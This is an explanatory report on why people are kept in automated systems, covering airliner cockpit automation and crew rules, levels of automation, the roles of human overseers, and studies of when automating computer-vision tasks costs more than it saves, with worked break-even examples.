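# Why people are kept in automated systems: the cost of full automation and public refusal of it

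## What it means to automate a task fully, and why feasibility does not decide it

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. It rarely removes everyone, and in many systems people remain beside a machine that could do most or all of the work alone. Before an airliner departs, for example, its pilots load a route into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft. The automation can then control the flight from just after take-off until landing. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2016) cites an estimate by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that crews use automation for 90 percent of flight time. Airliners still have two pilots, who now spend most of their working time monitoring.

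Engineers have also automated the remaining minutes, at least in trials. Airbus (2020) described a two-year programme called ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing), in which a commercial aircraft taxied, took off and landed by itself, guided by on-board cameras and image recognition. Of more than 500 flights, about 450 collected video for developing the software, and six tested autonomous flight, with five take-offs and landings each. Those thirty landings show that an aircraft can land itself this way, but they provide little evidence about how the system would handle rare events, such as an engine failure or a sensor blocked by ice. Airbus was also testing its own product.

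US law sets crew size largely without regard to any of this. The rule for airlines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires at least two pilots, even if the aircraft's certificate would allow one. CustomsMobile, a website that carries the federal rules, showed the same wording in February 2026. Smaller commercial operators must carry a second in command in aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, according to *Composition of flight crew* in the eCFR, the online edition of the rules. For aircraft with fewer seats, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception to second in command requirement* (2012) allowed an approved autopilot to stand in for the second pilot on many flights. The same autopilot could therefore replace a pilot in an aircraft with nine passenger seats but not in one with ten. The threshold is based on seats, though it may partly track difficulty because larger aircraft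 tend to be harder to fly.

### Inability, cost and refusal

A person may stay in an automated system for any of three reasons. The machine may be unable to do the task. Automating the task, or the last part of it, may cost more than it saves. Or passengers, workers or lawmakers may refuse to let the machine run alone. Only the first reason concerns technical feasibility, meaning whether a machine can do the task to the required standard, regardless of cost or objections. This report is about cost and refusal because they can keep people in place even when the machine can do the task.

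We can tell the reasons apart by imagining them removed one at a time. If the person would leave as soon as the machine became good enough, the reason was the machine's inability. If the machine is already good enough and the person would leave once it became cheap, the reason was cost. If the person would stay even if the machine were excellent and free, the reason is that somebody insists on having a person there.

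Real cases are usually mixed, and the cockpit contains all three. Cost is a factor in automatic landing, which works but currently depends on advanced ground equipment. Somebody has to pay for it at each airport, and a small airfield has few flights over which to spread the expense. Airbus (2026) presents landing by camera as a way to bring automatic landing to airports without this equipment.

The clearest refusal comes from unions. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a pilots' campaign against letting one pilot sit alone at the controls for parts of a flight. A later section returns to this proposal, whose safety a European study of airline cockpits has examined. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* argues in part that two pilots perform better because they check each other's work, share the load when things go wrong,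 and can each take over if the other falls ill. In principle, that argument would no longer hold if machines became good enough. But the resolution behind the campaign, which unions representing nearly 16.5 million workers adopted in 2024, also directs the federation to oppose any future cut in crew requirements, and that instruction would apply however good the machines became. The unions have jobs at stake, and the manufacturers and airlines have money at stake, so neither side's account of what is safe can settle the matter.

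Designers do not always separate the reasons for keeping people in a system. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, writes that many control engineers regard the person as a disturbance that good design should remove. Others accept people grudgingly, because regulators require them or because something improbable might happen, such as trouble in a nuclear reactor. These reasons cover refusal and inability but leave out cost, which decides many ordinary commercial cases.

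### Levels and stages of automation

There are many arrangements between doing a task by hand and doing it entirely by machine. Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. In 1951, a US National Research Council committee preparing for a national air traffic control system produced an early guide. It listed what each did better, crediting machines with speed and consistency and people with judgement and the ability to cope with variation. Such a list goes out of date as machines improve, and it omits what a machine costs and who objects to it.

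Sheridan and Verplank (1978) took a different approach in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They studied underwater vehicles that people steer from a distance, and asked how much of the control a computer should take over. The ten levels of their scale are listed below, shortened from the later version that Cummings reproduces.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
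| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

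The steps between levels are not equal in size. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. An inattentive person therefore causes delay at level 5 but lets every error through at level 6. From level 7 upwards the person has no say before the computer acts, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

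A single number still leaves out a good deal, because a machine may do one part of a task alone and have no share in another. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided tasks into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In an automatic landing, sensors and navigation systems gather the information, a computer works out how far the aircraft has strayed from its intended path, and the autopilot acts by moving the controls. The crew still decides whether to land or to break off and go round again. If the pilots instead land by hand while following guidance on their displays, the computer does the same gathering and analysis, but the pilots do the acting.

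Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the scale itself. He argues that a single line from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control for people. He prefers to measure human control and automation separately, so that a design can score high on both. One of his examples is a surgical robot whose automation lets the surgeon cut more precisely. He also concedes that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, must act too fast for anyone to intervene. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

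The history of spaceflight supports part of this criticism. In *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015), the historian of engineering David Mindell recalls that planners first expected the Apollo moon missions to be fully automatic, with the astronauts as passengers. In the end the astronauts handled the landings and the on-board computer gave them finer control over the descent, so more computing power had produced a less automated spacecraft. The levels are still useful for stating who makes the final decision, but they do not explain why a person makes it. A design may be at level 5 because the machine is weak, the final step is expensive or the law requires it.

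### The roles a person can hold

A designer who knows why a person is kept in the system must still decide what that person should do. One possibility is residual work, the part of a task left to people after partial automation. On an airliner, this includes entering the route and flying by hand just after take-off. FAA rules require hand flying up to 500 feet unless the agency has approved using the autopilot earlier.

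Supervising a task is a different job from doing it. A supervisor may do none of the task while all goes well, but must watch the machine and be able to correct or stop it. This duty and power are known as human oversight. Organisations can assign this role without preparing anyone for it. When the Office of Inspector General reviewed 19 simulator training plans at US airlines, only 5 specifically mentioned monitoring, although monitoring had become most of a pilot's job.

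Taking over when a system fails demands more than watching it, because the person must be able to do the task, or a harder version of it, at short notice. In 2009 a US Airways jet lost all engine power near New York, and the captain chose to land on the Hudson River rather than try for a nearby airport. Cummings points out that the flight computer helped him by trimming the aircraft and calculating the best gliding speed, which pilots find difficult to hold.

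People can also be kept in an automated system to take responsibility for the outcome. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a study by the FAA and industry, recommended that airlines make pilots responsible for the flight path at all times, whatever the automation is doing. A pilot can carry that responsibility for hours without touching the controls. But it would be unfair to give it to a pilot who had no power to intervene, because that pilot would only be there to take the blame.

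Lastly, a system may include a person because the people it serves want one there. A patient may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis that software made, and a defendant may want a judge to listen. More accurate software does not meet that wish, because a person's attention is part of what they want.

One employee often fills several of these roles. A second pilot, for example, does some of the residual work, checks the first pilot and the machine, and is ready to take over. If that pilot is removed, someone or something else has to fill each role, and a machine that can hold a course fills only one of them.

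### Full automation of a stated task

Full automation means that a machine does an entire task without needing a person while it runs. Under partial automation, people do part of the task. Which term applies depends on how the task is defined. Holding an airliner's heading, altitude and speed in cruise has been fully automatic for decades, but flying the same aircraft from gate to gate is only partly automatic, and running an airline is much less so. If a machine could do the whole task but the law still requires a person, full automation is feasible but the operator is not free to adopt it.

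A description of a task has to include the conditions in which it is done. The top two levels of the car industry's standard scale of driving automation are defined this way. In Shneiderman's paraphrase, a level 4 car performs all safety-critical driving in certain areas and in defined weather, while a level 5 car matches a human driver in every situation. Two engineers can therefore disagree about whether cars drive themselves and both be right, if one is thinking of a mapped city and the other of a mountain road in snow.

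Narrow conditions make the last person much easier to remove. Mining companies run driverless trucks day and night between fixed loading and unloading points. According to Cummings, the trucks followed their paths so exactly that they wore ruts in the road. The ruts made the road difficult for vehicles with drivers, so programmers had to add some variation to the trucks' paths. Ore hauling was fully automated, but people still drove other vehicles in the mine.

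People can also move out of the vehicle without leaving the system. Mindell told Dizikes in 2015 that the most advanced vehicles in space, under the sea and in the air still had "a driver or pilot somewhere in the network", and he predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. Companies have since put cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel, so he underestimated how far they could go without a driver in the car. His remark about the network has held up better, because these cars can still call on remote staff for help. A taxi service may therefore still depend on people even when a given trip is driven fully automatically.

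### What the machines can do in late 2026

The cockpit also shows how quickly technical inability is weakening as a reason to keep people in automated systems. In 2014 Cummings judged that computer vision still lagged far behind human sight in many respects, but in 2020 an airliner was landing by camera. Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, reported in October that Airbus's research arm had finished a three-year project testing AI-assisted ground operations from gate to gate, after 500 hours of trials on the tarmac. The Optimate system includes collision avoidance, safeguards against straying onto a runway, and a virtual assistant that interprets instructions from air traffic control. Some technical limits remain. In June 2026 Airbus called its camera-based landing system "far from commercial certification", partly because an aircraft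 has little spare computing power and engineers must be able to account for every line of the software. Airbus says the automation is meant to relieve pilots of repetitive work, and its designs for future cockpits still include a crew.

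## When automating a task costs more than it saves

Cost can keep automatic landing out of small airfields, and it can also prevent automation in ordinary work, such as inspecting goods or answering customers. A firm can test whether automation would pay by comparing its yearly cost with its yearly savings.

Automating a task saves money if:

*yearly labour saved > yearly running cost + (development cost + integration cost) ÷ years of use*

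The labour saved is the number of workers who do the task, multiplied by what each costs per year and by the share of the job the task takes up. Running cost covers computing, repairs and the staff who keep the system working. Development cost covers building the system, which for AI includes collecting examples and training a model on them. Integration cost covers fitting the system into the workplace, such as connecting it to cameras and databases and teaching staff to work with it. The firm pays for development and integration once, so the formula spreads these costs over the years of use. A stricter version would also discount later savings, because a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in five years.

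Labour costs rise roughly in step with the amount of work, while developing an automated inspection system costs about the same whether it inspects a hundred items or a million. The machine's cost per item therefore falls as volume grows, and it matches the labour cost per item at the break-even scale. Suppose the one-off costs, spread over the system's life, come to $90,000 a year, and an inspection costs $2 by hand and $0.50 by machine. Each automated inspection saves $1.50, so the firm breaks even at 60,000 inspections a year. A firm with 10,000 inspections a year would spend less by keeping its inspectors, although the machine would work equally well there.

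Small employers have too little of any one task for automation to save more than it costs. The same is true of large employers when a task is rare. A theatre's costume attendant, for example, checks how the costumes look under the stage lights once per production. The standards are new each time, so software trained to judge one show would be of little use for the next.

### The bakery example

*Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 working paper by Svanberg, Li and colleagues with funding from a joint MIT-IBM laboratory, illustrates the calculation with a small bakery. Its five bakers cost $48,000 each per year. About 6 percent of their duties consists of checking food quality by looking for spoiled ingredients, which a camera with suitable software could do instead. Automating this task would therefore save the bakery at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or roughly $14,000 a year.

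The researchers conclude that a computer vision system (software that interprets images) would cost far more than this. They do not price one for the bakery, but they assume the same engineering costs for every task, so we can calculate the gap. Their main estimate is for a complete project, in which six outside engineers and four of the firm's own spend six months building the system. They also consider a minimal project that needs only two engineers and has free data and computing.

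| | Complete project | Minimal project |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost to build | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Yearly maintenance | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Yearly cost over five years of use | $595,840 | $155,840 |
| Bakers needed to break even | 207 | 55 |

The last two rows are simple arithmetic on the paper's figures and leave out discounting and the cost of the data and computing that a complete project also needs. Each baker's checking is worth $2,880 a year, so a bakery would need 207 bakers for the complete system to pay for itself.

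Cheaper development alone would not make automation worthwhile for a bakery with five bakers. Even if the bakery got the minimal system for free, maintenance would cost more than eight times what the system saved. At the paper's rate of $16,666 a month for an engineer, a year's savings would pay for less than one month of an engineer's work.

Even $14,000 is a high estimate of the savings. Six percent of five jobs is less than a third of one job, which is too little for the bakery to eliminate a position. Each baker instead gains about half an hour in an eight-hour day, which is worth money only if they fill it with useful work. The 6 percent is also an approximation, because Svanberg and colleagues did not time anyone. They took ratings of how important each task is to an occupation from the US Department of Labor's O*NET database and converted them into shares of pay.

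### How many vision tasks are worth automating

The bakery is hypothetical, but the researchers applied the same reasoning to the whole US economy outside farming. They went through O*NET by hand and picked out 414 tasks that computer vision could perform, such as checking products at the end of an assembly line. They counted only the visual part of each task, so they included analyzing an X-ray for a fracture but left the diagnosis to the doctor.

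The researchers surveyed people who knew the work to learn how accurate each system would have to be. They recruited respondents through the online survey platform Prolific and asked for the "worst error rate" a worker could have and still count as qualified. An average of nine people answered for each task, and the researchers used the mean to set the required accuracy. For 33 tasks they found nobody who knew the job, so they used the average required accuracy of the other tasks, 92 percent.

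The required accuracy then determined much of the cost. Earlier research by some of the team describes how the number of training images a system needs depends on its accuracy and on how many kinds of object it must tell apart. The survey respondents also reported whether their workplaces already recorded suitable images and results, and how hard these would be to collect. The researchers used the answers to estimate a price per example, up to about $31. They added the costs of engineering, cloud computing and yearly retraining, which is needed because a model becomes less accurate as its surroundings change. They compared the total over five years with what firms of each size pay people to do the task.

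They found that 36 percent of US jobs outside farming include at least one vision task, but only 8 percent include one that the employer would gain by automating. Automation was attractive for 23 percent of the pay that goes to vision tasks. Vision tasks account for only 1.6 percent of all pay, so the attractive part is about 0.4 percent of the total. Stackpole, in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, an article for MIT's business school, writes that the barriers could leave about three-quarters of jobs unchanged, but the 77 percent for which automation was not attractive is a share of pay for vision tasks, not of jobs.

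Scale explains most of the result. The median employee works in a firm of 500 to 749 people, where almost no vision task would save enough to pay for a custom system. A firm of 5,000, larger than 99.9 percent of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by some of the same researchers, says that even an employer with more than a million workers would leave the last 15 percent to people. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told Stackpole that there are usually too few workers doing a task to justify the cost of a system.

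The exact percentage is less reliable than this pattern. The engineering costs for all 414 tasks come from one earlier demand-forecasting project that did not involve images. About 40 percent of the tasks need more than 95 percent accuracy, and the researchers had to extrapolate because they had no cost data in that range. Survey respondents may also have had only a vague idea of how many errors are tolerable. Svanberg and colleagues tested how much such uncertainties matter by changing one cost at a time. No single change, including cutting engineering costs to a fifth of the original estimate, raised the share above 33 percent. Doubling the value of the machine's work raised it only to 30 percent.

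### Falling prices and shared systems

The share of tasks worth automating grows slowly as prices fall because tasks differ so much in value. Some would not justify a system costing $1,000, while others would justify one costing $100 million, so each halving of the price makes only some additional tasks worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that vision systems would be worthwhile for half of the work by 2026 if their full cost fell by 50 percent every year, but for less than half even by 2042 if it fell by 10 percent a year.

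The price of computing is likely to fall faster than the other costs of automation. The researchers assumed that it would fall by 22 percent a year, but they expected the costs of data and engineering to change less predictably. As computing becomes a smaller share of the total, further cuts in its price save the firm less, and the total depends more on whichever cost falls most slowly.

Firms can also reach the break-even scale by sharing a system. If one supplier built the complete ingredient checker and rented it out, 42 bakeries with five bakers each would together have enough work to cover its engineering costs. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that automation would be attractive for tasks representing 88 percent of pay for vision tasks if a single system did each task across the whole economy. Sharing systems within each industry would be enough to achieve most of that gain. In *Economics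 of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) use a model that also allows partial automation. They put the share at about 11 percent for firms acting alone and also find that it rises sharply when firms share systems.

The 42 bakeries would still have to agree to buy. Sellers of business software close as few as 20 percent of their deals, according to a sales blog cited by Svanberg and colleagues, and each attempt costs money. Bakeries may store ingredients differently or photograph them in different light, so a system that works in one may need adjusting in the next. Some firms will also refuse to hand over the images a supplier needs. The researchers therefore simulated a gradual spread, in which each system handles more work every year. At 20 percent growth a year, much of the work became worth automating within a decade, while at 5 percent it took several decades.

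### What general-purpose models change

These estimates describe custom vision systems at roughly 2023 prices. A bakery today can send a photograph to a general-purpose AI model and ask whether the flour looks spoiled, without collecting any training images. The model's developer has already paid for most of the development and recovers the money from millions of customers. For any task the model can do unaided, this amounts to the shared system in the 88 percent scenario.

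Svanberg and colleagues partly anticipated this with their minimal project, in which an existing model already suits the task and the firm pays only for a small engineering team. Under that assumption, automation was economically attractive for 49 percent of pay for vision tasks, about double the main estimate. They doubted that general models would replace specialised ones entirely, partly because they expected progress in general models to slow, which now looks wrong. Their other reason, that general models lack firms' private data, has held up better. They describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A developer is unlikely to have trained a model on that firm's catalogue. The manufacturer can now supply the catalogue with each photograph, but somebody has to prepare it, connect it to the ordering system and keep it up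 to date.

That work is integration, and general-purpose models still require it. Engineers' time is nearly the whole cost of the minimal project. AI tools that write software could reduce that cost, which would help small firms most because they have the fewest items to spread it over. A subscription that required no engineering could bring the yearly cost below the bakery's $14,000. The outcome would then depend on two costs that the study does not price separately.

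One of these is checking, because if the bakers do not trust the software, they will review its answers before using flour or throwing it away. Suppose an inspection takes a baker 60 seconds and reviewing the software's answer takes 40. The saving then falls by two-thirds, to about $4,800 a year, before the bakery has paid for the software. If the baker has to open the sack and look again, there is no saving.

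The other cost is liability, or what the system's mistakes cost the firm. A firm can estimate it by multiplying the number of additional errors by the average cost of each. One extra bad batch a year that led to $15,000 in refunds and lost orders would wipe out the bakery's saving. If the software missed fewer spoiled ingredients than the bakers do, the lower cost of errors would be a reason to automate.

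The total cost of checking and errors rises with volume, while the cost of development is spread over more items. A firm that inspects ten times as many items has ten times as many verdicts to review and, at the same error rate, ten times as many mistakes to pay for. In the earlier example, a machine inspection cost $0.50 and a manual one $2. If checking and errors added $1.60 to each machine inspection, it would cost $2.10, and even the largest firm would lose money by using the machine. With a general-purpose model, whether automation saves money therefore depends less on the size of the firm and more on the consequences of a mistake.

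### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys fit the idea that development costs have become a smaller obstacle. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Bureau's figures by firm size up to October. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 21 to 24 percent in every size group below 50 employees, including firms with one to four. Hardly any of these smaller firms could have paid for a custom system. The figures are not comparable with those from before November 2025, when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function rather than only in producing goods or services.

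Other counts are higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. The gap is probably too wide to come from wording alone, so the two sources may well cover different kinds of firms.

A firm that uses AI may still be far from automating a task with it. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* describes a survey of 1,320 small British firms, in which 21 percent used AI regularly but only 6 percent had made it part of daily work across the business. Cost and a lack of skills and trust held firms back. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.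 Most of the executives used it themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. Nine in ten of the executives said it had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 about AI's effect on employment over six months, 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

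These answers are what we would expect if AI mostly saves fractions of jobs, like the bakers' half hour, but they do not establish that cost is the reason. Some firms may have found that the software was not good enough, and others may have started too recently to reorganise their work. A firm can also keep the same number of employees but change what they do. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed did expect AI to reduce employment at their firms over the following three years, but only by 0.7 percent.

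### Tesla's return to manual work

In 2018 the carmaker Tesla was falling behind in mass-producing its Model 3 on a highly automated production line. That April its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake". *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018) reported the remark and the company's turn back to human workers.

In its *TSLA Update Letter 2018 1Q* (2018), Tesla admitted to shareholders that it had made a mistake by "adding too much automation too quickly". It had introduced manual or semi-automated work in parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moves materials around the factory, and two steps of general assembly, and left the rest of the line as it was. Tesla called the change temporary and said it still intended to return to full automation. CleanTechnica (2018) reported that a new automated line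 for battery modules was coming and that Tesla expected it to lower operating costs further.

Tesla's finances improved after people returned. Greentech Media's *Tesla Confident in Model 3 Ramp-Up Target* (2018) reports that the Model 3's gross margin, the share of the sale price left after the cost of making the car, was negative in the first quarter of 2018. In its next letter, Tesla (2018) reported a slightly positive margin for the second quarter, and it later reported more than 20 percent for the third (Tesla, 2018).

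The published margins don't show whether people were cheaper than robots, because Tesla was also making many more cars. It averaged about 4,300 Model 3s a week in the third quarter, and higher output spreads the cost of a factory over more vehicles. Some of that output may have been possible only because workers had replaced machines that held up the line.

According to Tesla's own statements, it brought people back mainly because some machines did not yet work reliably, and it expected those people to leave once the machines did. Cost mattered mostly because unreliable machines delayed production. When one automated step fails, the steps after it soon run out of parts, and the firm loses sales of finished cars as well as the labour savings it hoped for. The break-even formula leaves out these lost sales. A firm that automates a step in the middle of a production line should therefore count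 as a cost the output it expects to lose while its engineers get the machine working. On a line that makes thousands of cars a week, that loss can exceed the price of the machine.

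## Why the last part of a task is the most expensive to automate

Under the break-even formula, a firm either automates a task or leaves it to people. Li and colleagues model a third choice, in which the firm buys a cheaper, less accurate system and keeps people for whatever the system cannot settle. In their model, the first large gains in accuracy are fairly cheap and the last small ones are very expensive, so a firm may save most by stopping short of full automation.

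### The cost of a partly automated task

Take a firm whose staff check products for defects. If people make every decision, the yearly cost is:

*labour-only cost = wτY*

Here w is the hourly cost of a worker, τ (tau) is the time one decision takes, and Y is the number of decisions in a year. At $40 an hour and three minutes per decision, 100,000 decisions cost $200,000.

If the firm brings in AI, the cost becomes:

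*cost with AI = [δ(1 − r(a)) + (1 − δ)]wτY + κ(a, Y)*

The symbol δ (delta) is the share of the work that AI could take over. Li and colleagues study computer vision, so their δ is the part of a task that depends on looking. A truck driver who inspects a vehicle also listens to the engine and feels the tyres, and that remainder, 1 − δ, stays with the driver. The system's accuracy is a, and r(a) is the share of the automatable work that a system of that accuracy saves, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The expression in square brackets is the fraction of the original labour that the firm still pays for. The last term, κ (kappa), is the cost of building the system and running it for Y decisions.

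The researchers call r = 1 "full automation", although people may still do the 1 − δ share. The label is accurate if the task is looking at the vehicle, but not if it is inspecting the vehicle.

A more accurate system lowers the firm's labour bill but raises κ. The firm should keep improving accuracy as long as the next gain saves more in labour than it adds to κ, and then check that the labour bill plus κ is below wτY. If it is, and rising costs stopped the improvements before r reached 1, partial automation is cheapest. If the total is above wτY even at that level of accuracy, the firm should leave the task to people.

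### Why accuracy gets steadily more expensive

Part of the cost κ is fixed. Li and colleagues estimate that the engineers who build and maintain a system cost about $3.5 million over five years, regardless of its accuracy. The rest grows with accuracy, because a more accurate system needs more training images, more training computation, and often a larger model that costs more each time the firm uses it.

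To measure how fast these costs grow, the researchers took an image-recognition model that had already learned from general pictures and trained it further on particular sorting jobs. They tried 80 combinations of model size, number of training images and number of categories. The results fitted a formula of this form, with the letters simplified here:

*H = K × (A/D^p + B/T^q + C/M^s + G)*

H is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how much uncertainty about the right answer remains after the model answers. D is the number of training images, T is the number of training steps, and M is the size of the model. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the experiments.

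Accuracy is expensive because the exponents p, q and s are well below 1. For a job with two categories, such as "defective" and "sound", the exponent on training steps is about 0.4. To halve the loss that comes from too little training, the firm must multiply the number of steps by 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7. Cutting that loss to a quarter takes 32 times the original number of steps.

The researchers also worked out how much of the visual work two systems of different sizes would save.

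| Sorting job | Visual work saved by the small system | Visual work saved by the medium system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

The medium system's model is twenty times as large and trains for five times as many steps, so training takes roughly a hundred times the computation. The system also uses four times as many images. On the two-category job, these increases save another 11 percent of the work. The additional 75,000 images alone would cost about $464,000 at the study's default price of $6.19 per image over five years, which includes replacing the images regularly.

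Tasks that consist of many small checks are harder still. The truck inspection may involve 20 of them, and an error in any one spoils the result. If the firm can tolerate errors in 4 percent of inspections, each check can go wrong only about 0.2 percent of the time. The firm must therefore pay for very high accuracy on all 20 checks, even though each looks easy.

### From accuracy to labour saved

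Accuracy alone does not tell a firm how much labour it will save, because people may still have to check the answers, as in the bakery. Li and colleagues make the connection through entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

*H_task = −Σ p ln p*

In this formula p is the probability of each possible answer, and the sum runs over all of them. When n answers are equally likely, the entropy is ln n, so a job with 500 categories starts with about nine times the uncertainty of a job with two.

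Suppose, as an invented example, that a worker sorts parts into 16 equally common types. Four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a part, because each one halves the possibilities. If software narrows the choice to two types, the worker has one question left, and the software has done three-quarters of the sorting. The general formula is:

*r = (H_task − H_AI) ÷ (H_task − H_req)*

H_AI is the uncertainty left after the software has answered. H_req is the uncertainty left in an ordinary employee's work, which is above zero because employees make mistakes too. Once the software does as well as the employee, r is 1 and the employee has nothing to add.

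The formula assumes that a person's working time falls in proportion to the uncertainty. Psychologists found such a relationship in the 1950s when they timed people choosing between signals, and later studies found similar effects in reading. These are quick choices, and the relationship may be weaker in jobs such as radiology. A radiologist who has to examine the whole image may need almost as long to choose between two diagnoses as between sixteen. The formula would then overstate the saving, perhaps by a lot.

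It also assumes that people do the leftover work at their old pace. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses the term "economic allocation" for giving people whatever would cost more to automate than to staff, and criticises it for ignoring how people work. Operators may be unsure whether they or the machine are responsible for a function, and the leftover tasks may not make a satisfying job. A worker who gets only the ambiguous cases, at irregular intervals, may well be slower at them than one who sorts parts all day.

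### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the defect inspection costs $200,000 a year in labour, and AI could take over 60 percent of it, so δ is 0.6. The automatable part costs $120,000, and the firm pays the other $80,000 whichever system it buys. It can choose from three systems, whose yearly costs are made up for this example and rise steeply with accuracy.

| System | r | Labour still needed | Cost of system | Total |
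|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Basic | 0.5 | $140,000 | $15,000 | $155,000 |
| Better | 0.8 | $104,000 | $35,000 | $139,000 |
| Complete | 1.0 | $80,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 |

The better system is the cheapest choice. It costs $20,000 more than the basic one and saves an additional $36,000 of labour. The complete system costs another $85,000 but saves only another $24,000 of labour, so the firm would pay as much as it did with no AI. The complete system works well, but an observer who saw people still inspecting products might wrongly conclude that the technology was not ready.

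Now suppose ten firms with the same task buy together. They can split $25,000 of the better system's cost and $100,000 of the complete system's cost, but each firm still pays for its own installation and use, which comes to $10,000 for the better system and $20,000 for the complete one. The better system then costs each firm $12,500, or $116,500 including labour. The complete system costs each firm $30,000, or $110,000 including labour. Automating the whole automatable part is now the cheapest option, although the technology and wages are the same as before. Six firms buying together would be enough to make it so.

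Full automation compares better with partial automation when firms share the system, because they can split the development cost, which makes up most of the cost of a complete system. A firm that keeps people to do the last fifth of the visual work has to pay them itself.

### How much vision work is worth automating in part

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 vision tasks in 263 US occupations. They asked 3,778 people how often workers make mistakes in each task and how often a blindfolded guess would be wrong. These people, whom the paper calls domain experts, were again Prolific users who said they knew the occupation. The researchers then used the AI model GPT-4o to estimate how many separate checks each task involves, how many categories each check has, and how much of the task is visual. Five researchers reviewed its answers.

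When each firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for vision tasks that account for roughly 11 percent of the pay for all such tasks. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of this, and full automation of the visual part makes up 2.4. These savings come from a few very large employers, and more than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing.

If all the firms in an industry group shared one system for each task, the worthwhile share would rise to 96.7 percent. With one for the whole economy, it would reach 99.6 percent, of which 95.8 points would be full automation. That is still less than 4 percent of all US pay. This increase probably overstates what suppliers could achieve, since the model leaves out the cost of selling a system and adapting it to each user.

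Tasks also differ in how far firms would automate them. Airport security screeners spend about 24 percent of their time on vision tasks, most of which involve sorting images into ten or fewer categories. If firms in an industry shared systems, nearly all of that work would be worth automating fully. Zoologists spend about 13 percent of their time identifying and counting wildlife from more than 250 possible species. Even with shared systems, software would save zoologists less than half of that work.

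Svanberg and colleagues had earlier estimated the worthwhile share at 23 percent for firms acting alone, about twice the newer figure. Their estimate includes all the pay for any task that a firm would gain by fully automating. The newer one includes only the labour that software saves, so a task that is four-fifths automated counts for four-fifths of its pay.

The newer study's assumptions are also stricter. It bases the required accuracy on workers' typical error rate, whereas the earlier study used the worst error rate a qualified worker could have. It raises engineering costs by about a fifth to allow for higher pay, though it also uses more recent wages for the workers. Li and colleagues do not reconcile the two results, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributes.

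### What errors add to the cost

So far the calculation includes nothing for the harm that mistakes cause. Li and colleagues justify this by comparing people with a system of equal accuracy, which should bring the firm similar benefits, and they leave the cost of errors to future research. But a machine and a person with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. The liability cost from the bakery example can be written as:

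*expected loss = error rate × volume × harm per error*

In the invented example, the shared complete system beats the shared better system by $6,500 a year. Suppose the firm makes 100,000 decisions a year and a serious mistake costs it $50,000. If removing the last people from the visual work lets through one additional serious mistake every eight years, the firm loses nearly all of that advantage. If a mistake can kill someone and the firm counts the harm as $12 million, one additional death per hundred years, or per ten million decisions, cancels the entire $120,000 a year that the complete system saves in labour.

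Few firms could detect a difference this small before buying. As a rule of thumb, to be 95 percent confident that failures are rarer than one in a given number of decisions, a tester needs to see about three times that number without a failure. The one mistake in eight years is one in about 770,000 decisions. Showing that a system fails less often than that would take some 2.3 million decisions without a failure, or 23 years of the firm's work. Ten firms that shared a system and pooled their records would need just over two years, provided nobody changed the system during that time.

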